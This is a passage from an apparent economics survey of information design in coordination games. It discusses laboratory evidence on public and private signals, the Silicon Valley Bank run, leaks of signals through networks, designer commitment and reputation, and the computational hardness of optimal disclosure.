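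Inostroza and Pavan treat θ as given and the test as a single event. In practice, supervisors get much of their information from the banks they are testing, and investors have repeated chances to run. The result that everyone should act alike is more general than the results about the form of the test. It extends to finitely many investors, investors without a common prior and investors who use only a few steps of reasoning, provided the regulator can predict from its own information whether funding the bank will be profitable.

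Commitment is probably the hardest assumption to meet, because a regulator who finds a bank just below the pass mark has a strong incentive to pass it. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a policymaker who instead signals through an intervention that makes attacking less attractive. If people's private information is relatively imprecise, signalling helps the policymaker when fundamentals are strong and hurts when they are weak. Repeated announcements may reduce the need for commitment. *Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) studies a designer who stays silent while players take the action she wants and releases inconclusive public information if they begin to lose faith. This policy makes the largest achievable equilibrium the only one, and the designer is willing to carry it out at every stage. A regulator who publishes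 results only once a year cannot respond in this way, so a single test depends more on a promise to fail weak banks.

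## Evidence from experiments and bank runs

In a laboratory, researchers can change what people know about a game without changing its payoffs, then see which equilibrium, if any, the players reach. Records of real bank runs show what people did but seldom what each of them knew.

### Public and private signals in a currency attack

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested the prediction that currency attacks are harder to foresee when everyone knows how weak the peg is than when people have slightly noisy private signals. In theory, such signals should leave only one equilibrium. Their 2001 working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, reports on 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona.

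In each session, 15 students repeatedly chose between a safe action, which paid T, and an attack, which paid Y if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z students attacked and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y raised the payoff from a successful attack and lowered the number of attackers needed. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private signal within 10 of Y. Every student made 80 choices with T = 20 and 80 with T = 50.

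With T = 20 and Z = 60, an attack at Y = 44 needs nine students to succeed. If everyone sees Y, everyone attacking and nobody attacking are both equilibria at any Y between 20 and 76. The table compares the predicted thresholds with the average value of Y above which attacks succeeded. Above the efficient threshold, a joint attack pays more than the safe action.

| T | Z | Efficient threshold | Predicted with private signals | Observed with private signals | Observed with public information |
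|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Public information did not cause the predicted instability. A single threshold cleanly separated failed attacks from successful ones in 24 of 26 cases with public information, but in only 9 of 24 with private signals. Thresholds varied about as much from group to group in both conditions. Public information did lower the threshold by 2.45 on average, which raised the chance of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points.

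Groups with the same payoffs thus tended to settle on similar equilibria, although the theory allowed them to differ widely. With public information, their thresholds fit those of a student who expects each of the others to attack with probability 2/3. Heinemann and colleagues estimated this probability from these results, so it describes behaviour but has not been tested independently. Successful coordination may also depend on how many people an equilibrium needs. No group settled on one that needed more than 12 of the 15 students. In earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, pairs achieved a better outcome that needed every member, but groups of 14 to 16 never did.

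### More precise signals

The global-game argument also predicts how behaviour changes as private signals improve. Szkup and Trevino tested this in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* with 202 students at New York University, who played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. The computer drew a number θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and the noise in the students' signals of θ had a standard deviation of 0, 1, 10 or 20. A risky action cost 18 and paid θ if both partners took it. If only one did, it paid nothing unless θ was at least 100. The safe action paid 0.

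If players know θ and it lies between 0 and 100, the risky action is worthwhile when qθ is at least 18, where q is the probability that the partner takes it. The efficient threshold is therefore 18 (q = 1), and the risk-dominant threshold is 36 (q = 1/2). With very precise signals, the equilibrium threshold should be close to 36. With noisier signals, players should rely more on the prior, whose mean is well above the cost, so they should take the risk at lower signals.

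| Noise in signals | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when students also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.1 | not tested |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The students did the opposite and were most willing to take the risk when signals were precise. When they knew θ exactly, over 77 per cent of them used the efficient threshold of 18. At a noise level of 1, their willingness to take the risk earned them an average of 34.5 tokens a round, compared with 23.6 in the predicted equilibrium.

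When signals were fairly precise, the students who stated their beliefs estimated θ about as well as Bayes' rule allows. Their beliefs about their partners departed from the theory. With almost no noise, a threshold of 19.2 makes sense only if a student at the threshold thinks the partner will take the risk with probability 18/19.2, or about 0.94. In the global-game argument, this probability is close to 1/2. When signals were noisy, students were more pessimistic about their partners than they would be in equilibrium, but their beliefs were close to what their partners did.

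Szkup and Trevino describe this pattern with a model in which players become more optimistic about their partners as signals improve. They find that other common models of limited rationality cannot explain it without strong assumptions. However, they designed their model to fit the results and do not explain where the optimism comes from. Playing with the same partner for 50 rounds might have built trust, but they found similar thresholds at a noise level of 1 when students changed partners every round.

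### The weight on public signals

In the beauty-contest model, people who want to match others should give more weight to a public signal than its accuracy alone justifies. *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) measured this weight with 288 students in Strasbourg. Each student had to choose a number close to both the state and a partner's number, with weight r on matching the partner. Both partners saw the same public signal, and each also saw an equally accurate private signal. The equilibrium weight on the private signal is then (1 − r)/(2 − r).

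A player who ignores the partner's choice gives each signal a weight of 1/2. This is level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player responds as well as possible to a level-1 partner and gives the private signal the weight

(1 − r)/2 + r/4.

| r | Level-2 weight on private signal | Equilibrium weight | Observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 to 0.49 |
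| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 in the limit | 0.18 to 0.33 |

The students favoured the public signal when matching mattered, but less than they would in equilibrium. At r = 0.25 and 0.5, most groups did not reach level 2, and 20 or 30 rounds of practice did not bring them closer to equilibrium. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) also found a weaker reaction to public signals than theory predicts, and attributed it to inattention as well as limited reasoning.

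Another possible cause is that people underestimate how much a public signal reveals about what others believe. When Cornand and Heinemann asked students to predict their partner's estimate of the state, the correct weight on the private signal was 0.25, but students asked early in the session gave it 0.43. In the published article (2013), they interpret the low weight on public signals as a sign of this mistake, but in the working paper they calculate that it explains only part of the gap.

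*Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (Szkup and Trevino, 2025) separates the difficulty of using information from the difficulty of predicting other people by comparing a simple game with a version that one person plays alone. Participants relied too much on their private information in the game but not in the one-person version.

These findings weaken the argument that public information can do harm. In the earlier calculation with r = 3/4 and private precision of 1, a public signal with precision 1/8 raised the loss from 1 to 1.33. If everyone used level-2 reasoning, the same signal would instead lower it to 0.94. Cornand and Heinemann prove that, with level-2 reasoning, a more precise public signal never lowers welfare in this model. However, the harm arises only if r is above 1/2, and the experiment had no treatments between 1/2 and 1. At r = 1, many groups went beyond level 2,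 so people may also do so when r is 3/4.

Private signals can make coordination harder when people care only about matching each other. At r = 1, inexperienced groups with both private and public signals earned an average of 77 points out of 100, while groups with only the public signal earned 92. When the second set of groups later received private signals as well, their average fell only to 88, a statistically insignificant drop.

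### Recommendations to two receivers

In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) tested information design with a version of the two-firm investment game. In the first experiment, 432 participants from student pools in Amsterdam and Munich played in pairs, with new partners each round. A computer gave them recommendations according to a rule they knew.

In the version with complements, a participant who invested alone gained 10 points in the Good state and lost 100 in the Bad state, compared with staying out. If both invested, each received an extra 30 points in either state. In the version with substitutes, a participant who invested alone gained 90 points in Good and lost 100 in Bad, and each received 50 fewer points if both invested. When the state was Good, the computer always recommended investing. When it was Bad, the computer made public recommendations to some pairs. It advised participants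 in other pairs privately and never told both to invest.

With complements and public signals, following a recommendation to invest is an equilibrium if the bad-state investment rate f is at most 40/70, or about 0.57. Ziegler used rates of 0.19, 0.48 and 0.71, and chose rates with similar expected payoffs for the other treatments. Across all treatments, participants followed about 90 per cent of recommendations at the lowest rates, 78 per cent at the middle rates and 66 per cent at the highest, where following is no longer an equilibrium. This equilibrium condition, called obedience, therefore predicts the direction of behaviour, but people follow gradually less often as the incentive to follow weakens, rather than stopping abruptly when it disappears.

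| Effect on investment of using public instead of private signals | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | +3 points | +9 points |
| Substitutes | −4 points | no significant change |

Public signals did better than predicted in both games. Participants followed public recommendations about 5 percentage points more often than private ones, and expected others to do the same. Ziegler's first explanation is that behaviour was noisier with private signals because they are harder to reason about. The second is that participants seemed to dislike being treated differently from their partner, since they invested less after being the only one told to invest in Bad.

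The second experiment had 360 participants. Some were senders, who chose the recommendation rule and earned more when others invested. Senders used public signals in 55 per cent of rounds, and more often with complements than with substitutes. Their median choice was the rule that would have been best for them if everyone had followed it. They underestimated how much less often people follow a more misleading rule.

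### Best-case and worst-case selection

With complements, there is also an equilibrium in which neither participant ever invests, because investing alone is worthwhile only if f is below 0.10. Worst-case selection therefore predicts no investment at the lowest and middle rates, while best-case selection predicts that participants invest 64 per cent of the time. They invested 44 per cent of the time, so a designer who relied on the best case would have overestimated investment. The worst case was too pessimistic, since only 4 per cent of groups almost never invested at the middle rates.

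Best-case selection works least well at the rates it recommends. A participant who sees a public recommendation to invest, and believes that the other will follow it with probability q, expects to gain from investing if

10 − 100f + 30q(1 + f) ≥ 0.

The minimum q rises from 0.25 at f = 0.19 to 0.86 at f = 0.48, so at the higher f even a modest doubt about the other participant is a reason to stay out. Moving from the lowest to the middle rates should have raised investment with complements by 12 percentage points, but investment fell by 4 points, a change that was only marginally significant.

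Some of the reluctance came from risk aversion rather than from the coordination problem. Ziegler also offered participants lotteries with the same risks as the recommendations but no partner whose choice they had to predict. At the lowest rates, 86 per cent accepted the lottery, and at the middle rates acceptance was 42 percentage points lower. A rule that leaves people almost no expected gain will therefore fail with many risk-averse people even if they trust each other completely.

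The same reasoning suggests a compromise for the government in the original investment example. If each firm thinks the other will follow a public recommendation with probability q, the highest bad-state rate it will accept is

f = (0.55 + 0.1q)/(1 − 0.1q).

This is 0.55 at q = 0, the worst-case limit, and 0.722 at q = 1, the best-case limit. It is 0.661 at q = 2/3, the belief that fits the currency-attack experiment. The 0.661 figure is only an illustration, because q depends on the game and falls as the recommendation becomes less attractive. A cautious government would estimate q for its own audience and leave a margin for risk aversion.

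The private messages that guarantee more investment may require more steps of reasoning than people can manage. The students in Strasbourg mostly reasoned through no more than two levels, and Heinemann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did not go beyond three. The design with random numbers, which may need about 100 steps, is therefore unlikely to work by reasoning alone, and the three-layer design is close to the limit. A government that doubts people will take the third step loses little by using two layers, since the average bad-state rate falls from about 0.632 to 0.6275.

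Even the simpler private design may do no better than public signals in practice. In theory, it raises the guaranteed average share of firms investing from 0.775 with public signals to about 0.814. That advantage would disappear if firms followed private messages 5 per cent less often, as Ziegler's results suggest they might. But Ziegler did not test layered messages. Firms might trust these more than the private recommendations in the experiment, because the first layer makes investing worthwhile whatever the other firm does.

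Limited reasoning also leaves the global-game prediction incomplete. In the earlier example with two depositors and noise of 0.1, two rounds of elimination determine a depositor's choice only if her signal is below 0.148 or above 0.852. In the laboratory, practice can replace some of this reasoning. About 11 of the 15 students in a typical currency-attack session used a sensible threshold in the first round, and at least 13 did in the last four rounds. But practice did not lead to the predicted equilibrium in every experiment, and depositors in a sudden bank run have no chance to practice.

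### Twitter and the run on Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, as Axios reported in *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023). Many of them belonged to the local start-up community, and some of its influential members had spread alarm about the bank on Twitter. Basak and colleagues suggest that the run arguably happened because people's information had become more similar.

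The main evidence on Twitter's role comes from *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), the study used about 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded bank stocks, posted between the start of 2023 and 14 March. During the run, the third of banks with the most prior exposure to Twitter lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. Falls in the value of the banks' assets and their reliance on uninsured deposits did not explain the difference. Banks with more Twitter exposure also had larger outflows of uninsured deposits in the first quarter.

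The timing of stock losses supports the same conclusion. Another version of *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* reports that heavier Twitter conversation about a bank predicted losses in its stock within hours, and that negative tweets were followed by immediate losses. This makes it less likely that exposed banks simply had some other weakness. But tweets and stock prices may both have responded to the same news, and stock prices mostly reflect investors' fears rather than depositors' actions.

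The study cannot separate the effect of more similar information from that of worse news. The prediction about concentration along the diagonal concerns changes in similarity alone, but a widely read negative tweet makes a depositor think both that the bank is weaker and that others have read the tweet too. Either belief could make her withdraw. Controlling for a bank's balance sheet does not solve this problem, because two banks with equal losses may have depositors who know different amounts about those losses.

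Twitter also let depositors talk to one another. Christoph Schiller, a co-author of the study, told Axios that it used to be difficult for depositors to coordinate. In the models, depositors receive signals and then act separately. If depositors used Twitter to announce or agree on withdrawals, they did more than that.

Cookson and colleagues' results do not show that depositors had a good equilibrium available, although in a 2024 presentation they ask why depositors end up in the bad one. If a bank is already too weak to survive, a run is the only equilibrium for well-informed depositors, and Twitter only makes it happen sooner. To show that similarity itself mattered, researchers would need to compare depositors who were equally well informed about equally weak banks but shared their sources to different degrees. The experiment on reporting harmful content varied similarity directly, but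 its participants, unlike depositors in a run, had a reason to leave the effort to others.

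## When signals leak, commitment fails or the problem is too large to compute

Every private design assumes that each agent sees only its own signal, which fails when depositors compare notes on Twitter. The theory also assumes that the designer can commit to a disclosure rule and compute the best one. How much she loses when each assumption fails depends on the game and on the equilibrium she can expect.

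### Firms that compare messages

If the two firms truthfully tell each other their signals before they act, the public forecast with a bad-state investment rate of 0.722 works as before, because both firms have already seen it. But the private design no longer guarantees a rate close to 0.632, because the pooled messages form a single public signal, and public signals cannot guarantee a rate above 0.55.

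The three-layer version of that design falls exactly to this limit. If the firms hold messages 1 and 2, or 3 and 1, their belief in Bad is just below 0.355 and investing is still dominant. If they hold 3 and 2, they learn that the state is Bad and stay out. That combination has a probability of 0.082 in Bad, which accounts for the drop from 0.632 to 0.55. The version with random numbers does much worse. Firms with two neighbouring numbers learn only that this is not one of the "stay out" cases, so at a target rate of 0.6 their belief in Bad is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, which is in the middle band. In the worst equilibrium, they then invest only when both have received the number 1.

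A partial leak can do more damage than complete openness. Suppose that when firm 1 has message 1 in the three-layer design, firm 2 overhears this 3 per cent of the time. When firm 2 overhears nothing, it becomes slightly more confident that firm 1 has message 3. The design left firm 2 almost nothing to gain from investing after message 2, so this small change is enough to stop it from investing. Firm 1 can then no longer rely on firm 2 to invest, so it doesn't invest after message 3 either. In the worst equilibrium, about one firm invests in Good instead of two.

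Morris and colleagues show that a designer who fears leaks can do no better than with a public signal, whatever form the leaks take. In their model, a sharing rule can send the players any further signals that depend on the ones they already have, and the designer expects both the worst rule and the worst equilibrium. The result holds if actions are complements and the designer prefers higher actions. One possible rule reveals every player's signal to all the others, so she cannot guarantee more than a public signal would. She can guarantee that much by sending a public signal, which leaves nothing to reveal. A sharing rule could still add coin tosses for the players to coordinate on, but these cannot push behaviour below the lowest equilibrium.

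Sharing the three-layer messages with each other keeps the firms from investing together in Bad when they hold 3 and 2, which raises each firm's expected payoff from about 0.041 to 0.078. Neither gains by lying, since both want to invest in the same cases. This changes if each firm also benefits directly from the other's investment, because it then wants the other to be optimistic. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) studies such spillovers among firms that report to a mediator. For some parameters, informative communication is possible only if complementarity is neither too weak nor too strong. If it is too weak, a firm benefits too little from learning about others' investments to resist the temptation to mislead them.

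Whether sharing forecasts helps a government that wants investment can also depend on which equilibrium the firms would otherwise play. When each firm had only its own forecast, with f = 2/3, they could invest after "high", with a bad-state rate of 0.667, or never invest. If they pool the forecasts, two "high" readings lower their belief in Bad to 0.308, and a single "low" proves that the state is Bad. The only equilibrium then has a bad-state rate of 0.444, which is below 0.667 but above the zero rate when firms never invest.

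Nakajima (2026), in *When Does Information Sharing Improve Decentralized Discovery?*, finds a similar dependence on equilibrium selection in a game that is not a coordination game, because players gain by choosing differently. Two searchers each pick one of two places, and those who pick the right one split a prize. Each has a clue that is correct with probability 0.6, and the clues may come from a common source. In the symmetric equilibria that Nakajima compares, sharing clues makes discovery more likely if the probability of a common source is between about 0.54 and 1. But without sharing, there is always another equilibrium in which the searchers go to different places and one of them is certain to succeed, so sharing cannot make discovery more likely than it is there.

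### Signals that spread through a network

*Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) models leaks as a network in which each agent learns the signals of its sources, meaning everyone from whom a path of links leads to it. With no links, every Bayes correlated equilibrium is possible, and when everyone is linked to everyone, all signals are public. Each agent must be willing to follow its recommendation when it also knows those of its sources. Its obedience inequality must therefore hold separately for every combination of recommendations to itself and its sources, with the sum running over the states and the recommendations that it does not see. A recommendation may also be a mixed action, which the agent randomizes itself, because if a mediator randomized for the agent, anyone who learned the agent's signal would also learn the result.

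The effect of a leak depends on which firm overhears the other. In the two-layer design, firm 2 is told to invest whenever firm 1 is, and sometimes in Bad when firm 1 is not. If firm 1 overhears firm 2's messages, it learns nothing it can use, and the average bad-state rate stays close to 0.6275. If firm 2 overhears firm 1's messages, it can tell when it alone has been told to invest and stays out, so the rate falls to 0.55. A government that knows which firm overhears more should therefore put that firm in the first layer.

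Galperti and Perego also consider a designer who can send signals to only some of the agents. She can pass a secret through two intermediaries without either learning it, by sending them signals that reveal the state only when combined. New links can therefore enlarge the set of possible outcomes by opening private routes to agents she could not otherwise reach, but they never do so if she can reach everyone directly.

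When messages travel only one step, more links can help the designer even if she could already reach everyone. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give the example of a company that needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. No client cares what the others do. Each initially believes there is a 1/3 chance that the software is good, and adopts it if that probability rises to 1/2.

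| Who shares reports | Highest chance that at least five adopt |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 14/15 |
| Four separate pairs | 8/9 |
| Each client with two neighbours in a circle | 14/15 |
| Everyone | 2/3 |

If the software is bad, the company can persuade each client at most half the time, or at most 4.5 clients on average. With private reports it can persuade exactly five clients 90 per cent of the time, so its overall chance of success is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 14/15. Clients in a pair see the same reports and act alike, so the company sometimes has to persuade six clients when it needs only five. In the circle, each client sees three reports but nobody sees everything a neighbour sees, so the company can give every client different information and do as well as it could with private reports. If reports travelled all the way round the circle, as they do in Galperti and Perego's model, they would be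 public and the chance of success would be 2/3.

A designer can also prepare for leaks without knowing where they will occur. In Haghtalab and colleagues' three-buyer example, a leak by the most sceptical buyer cuts the seller's expected payoff from a bad product from about 0.9 to 0.002. The seller can recover about 0.22 by sometimes telling buyers not to buy when the product is good, so that the leaked message no longer proves that the product is bad, but this loses some sales of good products. With n buyers and a supermodular objective, about log n leaked messages can make private persuasion no better than public persuasion. These buyers, too, do not affect one another's payoffs.

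### A designer who can misreport

Without commitment, the firms ignore the government's forecast, and no other set of messages would help. The government would never send a message if another led to more investment, so every message it uses must lead to the same amount. At least one of these messages leaves the firms thinking Bad is at least as likely as Good, so they stay out after that message and therefore after all the others.

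Commitment can also fail only some of the time. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who commissions a report and can influence it with some probability. They find that a small increase in this probability can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff, and that an increase can benefit the receiver. The public forecast shows how the drop happens. Suppose that with probability x an official can secretly replace the forecast and always announces "high". The government can compensate with a stricter rule, under which an untouched forecast is "high" in Bad with probability f, where

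x + (1 − x)f = 0.722.

At x = 0.5, f is 0.444, and the firms learn as much as they did under full commitment. The government loses nothing until x reaches 0.722. Beyond that, "high" is too common in Bad to persuade firms to invest, even if f is 0, and the average share of firms investing drops from 0.861 to 0. Under worst-case selection, investment collapses once x reaches 0.55.

Sometimes people cannot check how a designer produced each message but can count the messages. In *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022), a rule is credible if the designer cannot gain by tampering with it in a way that leaves the frequency of each message unchanged. Suppose that 30 per cent of a dealer's cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is good with probability at least 0.5. These are the same numbers as in the prosecutor example, so a dealer who could commit would pass 60 per cent of the cars,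 including all the good ones. But an unsold good car is worth more to her than an unsold bad one, so she would fail every good car and pass bad ones instead, keeping the pass rate at 60 per cent. Buyers expect this, so she sells nothing. A school that prefers to place its able students would not gain from swapping grades in this way, so its best grading rule is credible.

Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. A government that values investment equally in Good and Bad gains nothing by moving a "high" from one state to the other, so its 0.722 forecast passes the test. But if it values investment more in Bad, perhaps to soften a recession, it would announce "high" every time in Bad and only 72.2 per cent of the time in Good. The total number of "high" forecasts would not change, but the firms' belief in Bad after "high" would be 0.581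 and they would stay out. The test also needs many messages to count, so it suits a supervisor who grades fifty banks at once but not a government that issues a single forecast.

A receiver's ability to punish the sender can also replace commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a sender who may run more than one experiment. If the receiver has a suitable punishing action, some equilibrium gives the sender as high a payoff as full commitment would. A favourable result from any one experiment may then have to be stronger evidence than under commitment.

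### Reputation in place of commitment

Concern for its reputation can keep a government honest if it issues forecasts every year. Suppose it faces a new pair of firms each year, and all of them see every past forecast and the state that followed. After one false "high", firms never trust the government again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the government puts on the future. Honesty gives it an average investment share of 0.5. In a Bad year, a lie is worth 1 − δ and honesty is worth 0.5δ, so the government stays honest if δ is at least 2/3.

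The forecast with a rate of 0.722 is harder to sustain, because it sometimes has to be "high" in Bad and sometimes "low". The government will announce "low" in Bad, and forgo investment that year, only if "high" would cost it as much later. Future firms therefore have to punish a "high" in Bad even when the promised rule allowed it. Let V be the highest average share of firms investing that the government can sustain. In a Good year it gets at most (1 − δ) + δV. In a Bad year it gets at most δV, because "low" must be as good for it as any other announcement. Hence

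V ≤ ½(1 − δ) + δV,

which means that V is at most 0.5. However patient it is, the government does no better than by telling the truth.

The sender can do better when receivers see a less detailed record. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers. If all feedback is public, persuasion often requires punishment that lowers payoffs, even when everyone can check accuracy perfectly. If receivers see only coarse summary statistics, as they often do online, the sender can sustain the full-commitment outcome without this loss. Firms that see only summaries cannot punish each wrong forecast separately, so the government's average share would be 0.861 instead of 0.5.

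### How large the problem becomes

A designer also needs to find the best rule. With two states, two actions and n agents, a rule for recommendations has 2 × 2ⁿ probabilities, which is 8 for two agents and 2,097,152 for 20. Obedience adds only two inequalities per agent, so the problem's size comes almost entirely from the number of probabilities.

If the agents are interchangeable, only the number who invest matters. The linear programme then has 2(n + 1) variables, or 42 with 20 agents. Let sₖ(θ) be the probability that exactly k agents invest in state θ, and d(k, θ) an agent's gain from investing when k others do. An agent told to invest obeys if

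Σ ψ(θ) sₖ(θ) (k/n) d(k − 1, θ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over both states and k from 1 to n, and k/n is the chance that the agent is one of the k. For worst-case selection, one replaces d(k − 1, θ) with the average of d(0, θ), …, d(k − 1, θ), because the agent is equally likely to be anywhere in the hypothetical order. The programme still has 42 variables. Without symmetry, worst-case design needs a variable for every ordered list of agents in each state. There are 10 of these with two agents and about 13 billion billion with 20.

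Some coordination games are easy to solve even if the agents differ. When the potential and the designer's objective satisfy the convexity conditions of Morris and colleagues, the designer only needs to find the probability of joint action in each state, however many agents there are. She can do this by ranking the states.

### Which problems are hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Here, "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, review earlier results and add their own on congestion games in which each player picks one resource, such as a road or a market. The table combines these with the result on convex potentials. A dash means that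 neither work reports a result.

| Game class | Best public signal | Best private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who do not affect one another | hard even to approximate | fast if the designer's objective is easy to maximize, hard otherwise |
| Zero-sum games | hard | – |
| Second-price auctions | hard | – |
| Congestion: traffic with many small drivers | hard in general, fast for parallel roads with linear delays and few states | – |
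| Congestion: each player picks one resource | fast with few resources, hard with many | fast with few resources, open with many |
| Coordination: two actions and a convex potential, worst case | – | fast |

The congestion results do not carry over to coordination games, because congestion makes an action less attractive when others take it. But finding the best public signal must be hard in some coordination games, because it is hard for agents who do not affect one another. Such agents are the limiting case of a coordination game in which the bonus for acting together is zero, so a fast method for every coordination game would also work for them.

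The difficulty of finding the best public signal depends on the number of states. With two states, the agents' shared belief is a single number, the probability of Good. If investing is always more attractive in Good, raising that probability can only add investors to the lowest equilibrium. With 20 agents, there are then at most 21 different sets of investors, and the designer can find the best public signal by drawing the concave envelope of a function with at most 21 steps.

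Equilibrium selection complicates these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues' fast method for public signals assumes that players choose the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, but their hardness result for these signals holds whichever equilibrium they choose.

Leaks can limit what the designer achieves and also make the problem harder to solve. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies organisations in which managers see everything their subordinates see. There are two states, and the managers' payoffs do not depend on one another. In one example, a supplier needs two of three managers to buy. It always succeeds with private messages, but the probability of success falls to 5/6 if one manager sees the messages to the other two, and to 3/4 if the three form a chain of command. When the objective is supermodular, the problem has a simple solution with nested sets of adopters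 if nothing leaks, but leaks make it NP-hard even if every chain contains only three managers. The problem can still be solved quickly if the supplier cares only about how many managers buy and no manager reports to two separate superiors.

A designer who cannot find the best rule could publish the state instead. *The Power of Signaling* (Nachbar and Xu, 2020) bounds the loss from doing so, when she wants to minimize the players' total cost or maximize their total payoff, by the price of anarchy, which is the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome when players know the state. The bound holds because no signals can beat the best possible outcome in each state, and players who know the state never do worse than the worst equilibrium. For traffic with linear delays, the ratio is at most 4/3, so publishing the state raises total cost at most a third above the minimum.

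The same bound can be weak in coordination games. Suppose staying out of a project pays 0.1, and joining pays 1 if both players join and nothing otherwise. The worst equilibrium gives the players a tenth of the best possible payoff, so the bound guarantees only a tenth of what the best design could achieve.
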